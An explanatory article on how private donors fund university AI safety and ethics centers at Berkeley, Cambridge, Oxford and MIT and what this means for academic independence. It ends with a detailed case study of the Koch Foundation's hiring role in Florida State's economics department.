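# Donor Funding of University AI Centers and Academic Independence

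## What is a donor-funded university center, and what does academic independence mean?

A donor-funded center is a research unit inside a university that gets most of its core budget from private gifts or foundation grants. It usually has a director, a modest staff and a subject that cuts across departments. It is not a separate legal entity, so the university employs the researchers, holds the money and signs the contracts. A department funded by student fees, public money and many small grants can survive the loss of any one supporter, but a center often cannot. Many centers that study the safety or ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) are donor-funded, including well-known ones at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and MIT. Their dependence on donors raises the old question of how much say a donor should have over scholarship.

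### From first conversation to spending

Suppose a software founder wants to pay for a center on AI safety at a campus of the University of California. (The founder is invented. The rules are real, with some British ones alongside.)

The donor's first contact may well be a professor whose talk she admired, but the professor cannot accept the money. Each campus has a development office that runs fundraising and accepts gifts, and staff elsewhere need written authority to do either. In the university's agriculture division, UC ANR (2020), even people with that authority may not accept a gift for their own research project. The University of Leicester's *Philanthropic Gift Acceptance Policy* requires the fundraising office to lead or coordinate every request for money. In *Gift vs. Grant vs. Contract*, UC Irvine justifies a similar rule on corporate memberships on the grounds that the people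 who approve the money should not benefit from it.

The campus must then classify the money as a gift or a sponsored award. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) defines a gift as a voluntary contribution, made with a charitable motive, that gives the funder no substantial benefit and no control. Money given in exchange for a return is a sponsored award. This always includes money from the US federal government, as well as money for testing the funder's own products and money that gives the funder rights over the results. Even a clause requiring open-source release counts as control over results. If none of these criteria applies, staff consider less decisive signs, such as a detailed scope of work, a fixed end date or key personnel whom the funder must approve. The funder's own name for the money does not determine its classification, since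 private foundations call almost everything they pay out a "grant".

The next step is the gift agreement, the contract that sets the gift's purpose, payment schedule and conditions. If the founder's money may go only to research on AI safety, her gift is restricted. The University of Nottingham's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020) requires a gift agreement before a restricted fund can be opened, and the agreement should give the donor no influence over who gets a post, scholarship or award.

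A signed agreement may still need approval higher up. At Leicester, a gift is not official or publicised until an authorised decision maker approves it. At UCSF, the University of California's San Francisco campus, gifts above $5 million need the chancellor's approval, and those above $10 million or with commitments of more than seven years need approval from the university's president or governing board. At Nottingham, a committee of senior staff and volunteers weighs the ethics and reputational risk of gifts of £100,000 or more, and a committee at the University of Oxford oversees the acceptance of both donations and research funding. The money then goes into its own account, sometimes after the university takes a share. Under the University of Oxford's donor charter, the university takes 2.5% of each new gift, up to £250,000.

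When a donation is a true gift, the university, the department or "one or more named individuals" choose who does the work, according to the University of California's checklist. A donor who may not pick the staff can therefore still give to a particular professor, who then picks them. A donor who wants to choose research fellows herself is usually no longer making a gift, and UC Irvine would normally treat her money as a grant.

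In the following years, the founder receives reports on how the center spent her money and what came of it. These reports are compatible with a gift. If a technical report must satisfy her before she releases the next payment, that suggests the money is not a gift.

If the donor paid for five years, the center must ask for more money before the fifth year ends. The best-documented example of this renewal stage is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and became the largest funder of academic AI safety work. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the staff member responsible for a grant typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Near the end date, if the grant is eligible for renewal, a new investigation starts. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about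 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months, though renewals can go faster. In 2024, payment then took a median of 50 days for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. So a center that wants no gap in salaries may have to apply for renewal half a year or more before its money runs out.

### Who can stop the money, and when

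Four kinds of funding recur in the history of university centers. For academic independence, the important difference among them is who can cut off the money.

| Type of funding | Who can stop the money | When |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment (the university invests the gift, and the returns pay for a post or center indefinitely) | The donor, but only for sums not yet paid | Before each transfer; almost never afterwards |
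| Restricted gift (money for one named purpose) | The donor, for sums not yet paid; rarely, a clause returns the gift if its purpose becomes impossible | Before each transfer |
| Term grant (money for a fixed number of years) | The funder | At the end date, by declining to renew; earlier if payments depend on conditions |
| Sponsored research contract (payment for a defined piece of work) | The funder | During the work, if the university does not do what it agreed |

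The categories overlap. Most endowments are also restricted, and a term grant may count as a gift or a sponsored award depending on its terms.

A donor may be able to cancel the unpaid part of a gift. Donors increasingly pay through a family foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends payments), and the rules on these can complicate binding pledges. The University of California therefore accepts pledges that the donor may revoke, and the money becomes irrevocable only when it arrives. When a university announces a gift of $20 million over ten years, it may have received only one of ten payments, with the other nine still revocable.

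Term grants give the funder more control. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, most awards have an end date, and a university that has not spent or formally committed the money by then must return it or get an extension. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* go further by making payments depend on the grantee's compliance and the foundation's approval along the way, and by requiring the foundation's written consent to shift more than 10% in a budget category.

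An endowment therefore gives a center the most protection from its donor, but none from the host university, which still employs the staff and can reorganise or close the center. Donors can also remain involved after they give. If Oxford's academic priorities change, for example, the university discusses other uses of a restricted gift with the donor or the donor's representative.

### Academic freedom and academic independence

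Academic freedom is an individual scholar's freedom to choose topics, publish findings and criticise without losing a post or the funding for it. The classic American text is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", so long as they perform their other duties. A note extends the word "teacher" to researchers who do not teach, which is important for research centers because they may employ few people who do. The statement also treats economic security as necessary for academic freedom, and calls for permanent posts after a probation of at most seven years. A researcher on a three-year grant is formally entitled to the same freedom but has little of that security.

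Academic freedom in England is protected by statute. *Regulatory advice 24* (2025) sets out the definition that the Office for Students enforces as the regulator of English universities. Under this definition, academic staff may question received wisdom and put forward controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion.

Academic independence is a university's control, exercised through its faculty, over its appointments, curriculum and research, free of outside direction. The nearest equivalent in English law is "institutional autonomy" in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which covers a university's freedom to run itself from day to day, decide the content of its courses, and set and apply the criteria for hiring and dismissing academic staff. The same section lists academic freedom separately, so English law treats it as distinct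 from institutional autonomy.

The statutory idea of autonomy fits donor funding imperfectly, though. The section concerns the conduct of the regulator and ministers, and its definition of autonomy does not mention research. A university also meets that definition when managers make every decision alone. The words "through its faculty" matter for gifts because a vice-chancellor who badly wants the money is poorly placed to resist its terms.

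Suppose the university gives the founder a veto over the appointment of the center's director and senior researchers, and she uses it to get a staff who share her worries about AI. After that she never interferes. When one of the researchers changes his mind and publishes a harsh paper about her company, he keeps his job, his budget and his prospects. Every scholar in the center has full academic freedom, but the university has lost its academic independence there because an outsider decided who those scholars would be.

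A university can also restrict academic freedom without losing its independence. In one of the Office for Students' hypothetical cases, a professor wants to interview former police officers who took part in torture. Her university's ethics committee agrees on condition that she leaves out any officer who trained at that university, because staff fear for its reputation. The professor has lost part of her freedom, although nobody outside the university gave any direction.

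Some arrangements damage both. In another of the regulator's examples, a foreign body partly funds an institute, and some staff come through a hiring process abroad, with an ideological test for getting and keeping the job. The regulator thinks the university should probably now remove the test or end the arrangement.

### Four routes from money to scholarship

A donor can influence a center through contract terms, the choice of people, the choice of topics, or fear of losing the next grant. Some of these leave much more evidence than others.

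Donor influence leaves the most evidence when it is written into a contract. Anyone who obtains the agreement can see that a donor has a seat on a hiring panel or a right to approve the yearly plan. The best-known case is the Charles Koch Foundation's early agreements, which put its representatives on hiring committees and oversight boards. Dreiling and García-Caro (2025), in their *Editors' Introduction* to an issue of the AAUP's *Journal of Academic Freedom*, also warn about side letters and donor advisory roles, which a reader of the main contract might never see.

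A donor can influence a center's research by choosing whom to fund, without any clause in the gift agreement. A donor who funds only scholars who already agree with her has no reason to instruct them. This is a selection effect. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives the Chicago School of Economics as an example. In *Big university donors are distorting research agendas* (2023), she writes that libertarian philanthropists hand-picked like-minded researchers after the war and funded them generously. The donors did not have to tell researchers such as Milton Friedman what to think.

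Universities themselves can shift topics in a similar way. In *From Stakeholders to Shareholders*, Claudine Gay (2025), a former president of Harvard, describes how donors mention an interest and universities then create posts and centers to match. She calls this a "strategic hire," although the term is less about individuals than about subjects. Faculty learn to phrase their questions to fit those interests.

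Fear of losing the next grant is the hardest kind of donor influence to document, because the evidence would be a paper that nobody wrote. Gay calls one form of it the "quiet veto," in which administrators imagine a donor's objection and drop a plan, though the donor has said nothing. She draws on her own years as a dean and president and offers no count of cases, so her account shows how the mechanism works but not how common it is. It is also hard to regulate. The Office for Students expects universities to amend or end a funding arrangement if the funder presses researchers to reach or avoid particular results, but a funder whose objection is only imagined has not pressed anyone.

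### The case for private money and the case against it

The main argument for taking donor money is that private donors will fund subjects that public funders avoid. A public agency typically relies on panels of established researchers, and a new subject has few researchers, journals or students. The agency may also have to defend an odd-sounding project to a legislature. A donor can decide alone and at an early stage. Much of the private money for AI safety has gone to field-building, which means funding people, centers and training to establish a new research subject.

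Private money can also come with very few conditions. In 1930 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Fuld, who had sold their department store to Macy's, gave five million dollars to start the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Gay, Bamberger's instruction was "I don't care what you do, just do it right." Gay tells the story because she thinks such restraint has become rare, so it isn't good evidence of how donors usually behave. In 2023 the hedge fund manager Kenneth Griffin gave Harvard $300 million, and Oreskes, a critic of donor influence, praised the gift for being unrestricted.

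Another argument for donor funding is political. Governments also attach conditions to their money, and a university with a second source of funding is in a better position to refuse them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from opponents of large donors. Dreiling and García-Caro recount how the US Department of Justice demanded sweeping policy changes from the University of California, Los Angeles in 2025 in exchange for restoring $584 million of research funding. They also recall that the US government designed its Cold War support for area studies to serve national security.

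The case against donor funding starts from resource dependence, the idea that organisations adapt to a funder's priorities to keep the money they need. Dreiling and García-Caro build on this with the channeling thesis. According to this thesis, when universities, nonprofits or social movements depend on foundations or rich individuals, their agendas drift toward moderate work that fits the existing system, and the range of acceptable dissent narrows over time. Funders can cause this drift without giving orders. By funding professional advocacy and policy research but not disruptive demands, they help decide which kinds of change people can think about.

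The thesis comes from the study of social movements. Its prediction that donors steer work toward moderate themes looks doubtful for AI safety, where donors have paid for work on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Donors could still pull scholars toward whatever they care about, though. Dreiling and García-Caro concede that endowing a scholarship or renovating a library need not carry the risks of a gift with an ideological purpose. Noah Drezner, a contributor to their issue, sees a double standard. According to the *Editors' Introduction*, he asks why critics condemn donor influence while often celebrating faculty activism such as boycott and divestment campaigns.

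Much of the disagreement depends on how concentrated the money is. Oreskes argues that philanthropy tilts universities toward the views of the wealthy, and asks which libertarian billionaire would fund a serious effort to end homelessness. A defender can reply that money for a neglected subject takes nothing away from research on homelessness. That is a fair reply when the donor is one source among several. But if two or three funders pay for nearly everyone in a subject, their preferences determine which questions get studied, and a scholar who falls out with them has nowhere else to apply.

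## Who has paid for the AI centers at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and MIT?

A few large donors have paid for most of the best-known AI centers. The one at Berkeley started with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. At Cambridge, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave one center its first funding, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research foundation, gave another its core budget. Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, paid for the humanities building that houses Oxford's AI ethics institute and for a large part of MIT's college of computing. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, which have both closed, relied heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy.

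### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. His partners were three other Berkeley professors and four from Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy published an unusually full account of the grant after Berkeley staff had reviewed the text.

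Open Philanthropy had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work. Early in 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year, and the two began discussing a new center. Open Philanthropy expected a center to make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and to lead people already in the subject to spend more time on it and do better work. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would secure the subject's place within mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy was then studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and its impression was that the successful ones had very often founded academic centers.

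Open Philanthropy also chose to fund the center because of Russell himself. It judged him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of, and thought he communicated well and had a good reputation. Choosing a researcher who already shared its concerns is a selection effect, and the funder was open about it. It was less specific about the research, listing only topics the center "may focus on". These included inverse reinforcement learning (in which a machine infers what people value from what they do), the inconsistency of human values, and trade-offs between different people's values.

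The center would probably not have existed without a large grant, since Russell did not plan to announce one without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder who would consider providing that money soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. But the decision was months away and competition was strong, so Open Philanthropy chose the size of its grant without waiting. Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of the first-year budget and about a sixth of the later one.

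Open Philanthropy was also experimenting with written forecasts so that it could check its judgment afterwards. For CHAI it recorded a 50% chance that after two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Neither condition was very demanding, since the spending target was the top of Russell's own estimate for year one and one adviser's favorable view could satisfy the reputation condition. More important for academic freedom, Open Philanthropy defined success in the forecast by the center's size and reputation, without mentioning any particular finding.

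Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the later grants. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a $200,000 supplement over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the main renewal, made in January 2021, as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure the funder updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the founding rate, and the grant was due to run out around the start of 2026.

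More money reached CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that supports the center's work. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years, partly for machine learning researchers whom BERI hired itself, and another $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. The largest of these grants, $1,126,160, was about as much as one year of the founding grant and paid mainly for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. The University of California's rules on who may choose staff cover gifts to the university, but they may not cover a researcher on an outside nonprofit's payroll.

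### How concentrated was Russell's funding?

Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other sources of money in 2016, which allows a rough calculation of how much he depended on one funder. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, can be applied to funders by squaring each one's share of the total and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if one funder pays for everything, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if two funders pay half each, and 1/*n* for *n* equal funders. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

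| Funder | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (the new grant) | $5,555,550 | 72.4% | 0.524 |
| Leverhulme Trust | $1,500,000 | 19.5% | 0.038 |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 | 4.4% | 0.002 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | $280,000 | 3.6% | 0.001 |
| Total | $7,675,550 | | 0.565 |

The index is about 0.57, so Russell had four funders but was about as dependent as someone with 1.8 equal ones.

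The number is crude because the grants cover different periods and purposes. The Leverhulme money was spread over ten years and Open Philanthropy's over five, which comes to $150,000 and $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's share of that combined amount was 88%, equivalent to about 1.3 equal funders. The older grants supported Russell's own research and his students, and he had already committed most of that money or soon would. The new grant was for a center with eight professors, and the other professors may have had grants that Open Philanthropy did not list. The total also excludes the professors' university posts.

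If the NSF application had brought in $7 million, the index would have fallen to about 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders, and the government would have replaced Open Philanthropy as the largest funder. A big public grant can do more for a center's independence from its donor than several small private ones, although the center then depends heavily on that grant.

Known private funding was even more concentrated in later years. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (which looks for the most effective ways to do good), gives totals up to June 2022. By then Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million, 95% of the listed total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy's true share was probably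 lower, because the page lists only funders close to the movement and no public money.

### Cambridge's two centers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge started much smaller. Tallinn founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees to study threats to humanity's survival. He initially gave it close to $200,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* CSER was one of 11 organisations he supported, each with a different approach to AI safety, hoping that one would work. The center also studies climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which Tallinn called "gateway drugs" that might draw people in and then get them worried about AI.

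CSER then found two more private donors. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation, and Victoria Elenowitz managed an investment fund in New York. Their gifts paid for a year of workshops, networking and publicity, and for grant-writing and fundraising to bring in money from other sources. CSER had meanwhile applied to the European Research Council, a public funder, for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The council ranked the bid highly but turned it down in the final round.

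The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a project under Price that the foundation supported from October 2015 to September 2018. According to the EA Forum, CSER had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. That sum and Tallinn's seed money come to about $400,000, which could not have paid the center's 20-odd researchers for long, so most of CSER's budget must have come from other sources. Tallinn's founding gift alone does not justify calling it his center.

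CSER also produced the proposal for Cambridge's other AI center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), CSER's executive director, who had helped to develop the proposal, announced the grant in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*. It provided £10 million over ten years for research on AI's short- and long-term opportunities and challenges, and funded about ten new postdoctoral posts across the partner universities. Cambridge leads the center, which has branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Russell was in charge of the Berkeley branch, and the $1.5 million over ten years from Leverhulme in his accounts is presumably its share.

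The Leverhulme Trust ran a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking" and picked four new centers, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. That wording does not name a subject, so the academics brought the topics and the trust chose among their proposals. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had settled on AI risk before it chose the center at Berkeley. A donor can influence scholarship either way, but a competition gives scholars more say over what they propose.

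CFI opened in October 2016, and Price described the trust's ten-year grant as its core funding in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. On that schedule, the grant ended in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh said at the outset that the center would try to build on the grant with longer-lasting funding. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now invites philanthropic donors and companies to become partners. CFI and CSER both belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and both have recently gained faculty members who teach. Such posts may be more likely than short research contracts to outlast any single grant.

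### Schwarzman's gifts to Oxford and MIT

Schwarzman's £150 million gift to Oxford in 2019 was for much more than the Institute for Ethics in AI, though people often quote it as the institute's budget. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes a new building for seven subject areas, from English to theology, with a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. The institute, part of the Faculty of Philosophy, is one occupant. The university did not say how much of the money the institute would get. It said it would use the gift to start a campaign for further donations for the building and academic programmes.

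The Institute for Ethics in AI has since moved into the building. According to the institute, Schwarzman's gifts now total £185 million, the largest in Oxford's history. The 2019 announcement described the gift's purposes but not its terms, so it does not show whether he has any say in the program or when the payments were due. Some students and staff objected to Schwarzman as a donor. However, a donor who has paid for a finished building has little left to withhold as leverage, unless the university hopes for more gifts.

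Schwarzman had already given MIT $350 million in October 2018. MIT News announced the gift as the central part of a $1 billion commitment to computing and AI, which would create the MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing. MIT had raised $650 million of the total by then, according to Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* (2018), so Schwarzman's gift made up more than half of the money raised.

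Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) called the MIT college another center for studying the ethics of AI. Ethics was part of the plan, but MIT intended the college to be a hub for computer science, AI and data science that would "reorient" the whole institution. It planned 50 new faculty positions, some joint with other departments, which would nearly double its academic capacity in the area. A gift on this scale affects appointments across a university, including in departments that never dealt with the donor. But withdrawing funding would do much less damage to a college full of professors with permanent posts than to a center like CHAI, because MIT would have to keep paying the professors.

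MIT's Media Lab also ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The initiative had raised $26 million by 2017. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) names four funders: the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. A program with several funders is more likely to survive a dispute with one of them.

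### What outsiders can find out

The public record is more complete where funders publish their own grants than where outsiders must rely on a university's fundraising pages. At Cambridge, the donation page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) doesn't list earlier donors. Neither does that of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), although the center is named after its main funder. An older version of CSER's *Support us* page thanked a group of benefactors "amongst others", so that list was also incomplete.

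| Center | Main known funding | Date and length | Purpose | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy: $5.56 million, $0.2 million, $11.96 million, plus grants through BERI | 2016 (five years), 2019 (two), 2021 (five) | Launch, student research, expansion | Open Philanthropy publishes sums and lengths, and its reasons for the first grant |
| CSER, Cambridge | Tallinn: close to $200,000; later Wage, Elenowitz, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | From 2012; Templeton project 2015–2018 | Start-up costs, then research on extreme risks | Some donors' names, few sums |
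| CFI, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust: £10 million | Announced 2015, ten years | Short- and long-term effects of AI | Donor, sum, length and method of selection |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Schwarzman: £150 million, now £185 million, for the whole humanities center | From 2019 | Building, posts and scholarships across the humanities | Donor and total; the announcement gave no separate figure for the institute |
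| Schwarzman College of Computing, MIT | Schwarzman: $350 million of a planned $1 billion | 2018 | Computing and AI across MIT | Donor, sum and plans, with MIT News' *FAQ on the newly established MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing* |

Even for CHAI, the published account is the funder's description of its grant. Any donor rights would appear in the gift agreement, which is a separate document. The only term outsiders can always see is whether a project carries its donor's name. Both of Schwarzman's projects carry his, and CFI carries Leverhulme's. CHAI and CSER are not named after donors.

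### Larger gifts and a new group of donors

On September 30, 2026, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) announced a $3 billion gift from the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, which is far larger than the grants to AI safety centers. The university called it the largest single gift ever to an American university (Hollingsworth, 2026). Of the total, $2 billion will build a campus in Miami for about 3,500 students. Another $500 million will go to the computer science program in Pittsburgh, which will be named after Griffin, and $500 million will go to other projects there that the university has not specified.

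Carnegie Mellon's computer science gift alone, $500 million, is 90 times CHAI's founding grant. The comparison is a little unfair because the gift is for a whole school, and only some of its work will concern the risks of AI. The university's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026) states that the aim is to make the school a "global powerhouse" whose students and research address emerging global challenges.

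Griffin's gift to Carnegie Mellon is quite specific, at least for Miami, unlike his unrestricted gift to Harvard in 2023. The new campus will have "grand challenge areas" such as national security, energy and advanced manufacturing instead of conventional academic majors. Griffin and the university described these areas together in a news release, but it is not clear who thought of them, which matters more for academic independence than the name on the school. Franklin (2026) reports in *CMU got a record $3 billion donation toward a new campus* that, by Griffin's own account, posters of undergraduate research first persuaded him to invest in Carnegie Mellon.

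Universities also have more reason to accept such offers than they did ten years ago. Hollingsworth lists falling international enrolment, shrinking classes of high school seniors in many states, and rising costs for fuel, healthcare and technology. Federal research money has become less dependable too. In 2025 the US government withheld $584 million from the University of California, Los Angeles, more than Griffin is giving to computer science at Carnegie Mellon.

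AI research has become more expensive. One AI scientist told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that ten years ago a researcher could train a model for a well-regarded paper on a laptop. By early 2025, OpenAI was spending more than $100 million to train its latest model. Companies now outspend philanthropists by so much that donors have largely stopped trying to compete in building models and look instead for neglected work such as safety, ethics and policy. That should help centers like those at Berkeley and Cambridge. But as costs rise, a grant of CHAI's original size buys less of the equipment a center needs to study current systems.

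The next large donors will probably be people who got rich from AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of the founders and employees of the AI company Anthropic at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion across all causes in its twelve years.

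TNW describes Berger's number as essentially Ransohoff's model over again, so it doesn't independently support hers. TNW also calls Coefficient the largest expected beneficiary of the new money. The 10% payout is an assumption, and at 5% the total would be $18.5 billion. Berger's forecast also depended on both companies completing their planned stock market listings. Ransohoff thinks the annual figure could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations double and donors pay out faster. A fall in valuations would shrink it, and TNW points out that the money for checking AI companies would then dry up just when those companies were in trouble.

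Nobody knows how much of this money will reach universities. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, which is about twice what it had given CHAI directly since 2016. Donors who care about AI safety can now choose among independent organisations that hire faster than a university and have no faculty senate to consult. Universities that want this money may face pressure to offer donors some of the same freedom.

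## What did the Koch Foundation's gifts buy at Florida State and George Mason?

The Charles Koch Foundation's agreements with Florida State University and with George Mason University in Virginia gave it a formal role in choosing professors and reviewing their work. At Florida State, the money also paid for courses, graduate fellowships and a student club. It is much less clear whether the money changed anyone's research conclusions.

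Charles Koch runs Koch Industries, one of the largest private companies in the United States, and has funded libertarian causes since the 1970s. According to the Center for Public Integrity, foundations that he and his brother David controlled gave more than $12.7 million to 163 colleges and universities in 2012. Florida State and George Mason are public universities, so outsiders could request their contracts under open records laws. UnKoch My Campus, a campaign against Koch's university gifts, and a student group called the FSU Progress Coalition did much of the research. Both wanted to end the gifts, so their commentary needs more caution than the contracts they quote.

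### The Florida State agreement of 2008

Florida State gave its agreement with the Koch Foundation to Inside Higher Ed in May 2011, after one current and one retired professor had criticised it in a local newspaper. The plan was to spend up to $6.59 million, mainly on faculty posts in the economics department, with $1.5 million (23%) coming from the foundation and the rest from other donors. *Billionaire's role in hiring decisions at Florida State University raises questions* (Hundley, 2011) reported that the recession had since shrunk the plan from six posts to two. By then the foundation had also given nearly $500,000 for graduate fellowships.

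The agreement began with a statement of "Objectives and Purposes", under which the programs were to advance the "free voluntary processes and principles" that promote well-being, individual freedom and prosperity, based on constitutional government and private property. The later clauses on hiring, evaluation and withdrawal all referred to this statement.

A three-member advisory board controlled the money. The foundation chose the members in consultation with the chair of the economics department. All three were economists, and two worked at Florida State. In each search, a faculty committee drew up a list of candidates, and the board recommended which of them were qualified to receive funding. After the faculty picked a finalist, the foundation's money could not pay for the post without the board's approval. According to FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus' *A Student Review of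 FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015), the board had to be unanimous. The foundation's own representative could therefore block a candidate even if both Florida State professors wanted to hire her.

The donor's influence continued after hiring. A campaigners' dossier, *Examples of Koch demanding undue influence*, quotes a clause requiring each professor's annual review to evaluate how well he or she had advanced the agreement's objectives. The professors who later examined the agreement for the university thought this might breach the faculty's union contract. A separate teaching post, without tenure, depended on satisfactory annual evaluations by both the department and the board.

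An attachment to the agreement also let the foundation end its funding on 15 days' notice if the university had not fixed whatever the foundation complained of. Bruce Benson, the chair of economics, told Hundley that the university had promised to keep the tenure-track professors if that happened. This promise protected the professors and extended the gift's effect. A tenured professor can stay for 30 years, so a donor who pays for the first few helps choose someone whose salary the university will cover for the rest.

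In a 2007 memo, Benson told his colleagues that he had not intended to stay on as chair, but that the foundation would not commit the proposed sum unless he did. The budget included $105,000 to persuade him to stay. One of his own doctoral students worked for the foundation and helped negotiate the deal. Eric Barron, who became Florida State's president after the signing, later called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. Benson also wrote in the memo that the donors wanted faculty who would teach students the benefits of markets, and would not fund a department that refused to hire them. He added that there was "clearly" a danger in this.

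Some news reports also blamed the agreement for a course that required students to read Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Hundley traced the course to a separate grant from the bank BB&T, which had similar arrangements with about 60 schools.

### The first hiring round

The department interviewed candidates in January 2009 at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in San Francisco. Foundation officers asked to sit in, and the department refused. Members of the interview team then learned by chance that a foundation representative was contacting candidates for lunch or similar conversations without telling the team. The Faculty Senate, a body of elected professors, described the episode in its 2011 review of the agreement. *Koch Oversteps of Academic Freedom* (2016), by UnKoch My Campus and FSU Progress Coalition, quotes the review. Campaigners call these meetings "parallel interviews",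 a stronger term than the review uses.

Sources disagree about how many candidates the foundation's side rejected, but the best estimate is about two-thirds, based on both President Barron's account and the campaigners'. Barron told Inside Higher Ed that the advisory board had cut a group of 50 to 17, a 66% reduction. AlterNet's *Investigation Reveals the Extent the Koch Empire Is Willing to Go* (2017), an article on a new campaigners' report, gave the figure as 34 vetoes out of 52, or 65%. These two figures are close enough that they probably describe the same cut, with Barron using round numbers. Hundley put the share lower, at nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions. An early draft of the Faculty Senate's review gives no count of candidates.

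A cut this large matters even though the faculty made the final choice. If 18 of 52 candidates were left, and the board's objections had nothing to do with how the faculty ranked them, the department's first choice had about a one in three chance of still being on the list, and its top two had only about a one in nine chance of both being on it.

Barron told WFSU (2011) that the two people hired weren't even on the list of the foundation's representative on the board. The foundation still had to accept them, and Hundley reported that it "ultimately agreed" on them. So the faculty picked the two professors from a field that the donor's board had narrowed.

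### The university's defense and the 2011 review

David Rasmussen, the dean responsible for economics, told Hundley that the two hires let him offer eight more courses a year and that it would have been "irresponsible" to turn the money down. Barron argued that the faculty had proposed, interviewed and selected every person hired, and that nobody had told them whom to hire. If the board refused to pay for someone, the university could still hire that person with other money. He said the university would have crossed a line if the foundation itself had approved or rejected hires. But the foundation chose the board and had a representative on it, so the board had little independence from it.

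To support his case, Barron asked whether it would be undue influence for an advisory board to object if a donor paid for sacred music and the faculty proposed a jazz musician. It probably wouldn't be, because the donor has restricted the subject and the jazz musician works on a different one. The comparison doesn't hold for opinions, though, since a scholar of sacred music can be an atheist. Florida State's agreement, as restated in 2013, required the university to recruit professors "who support" the objectives. An economist who concluded that property rights often hold back social progress would be working on the right subject but would be a poor fit for the post.

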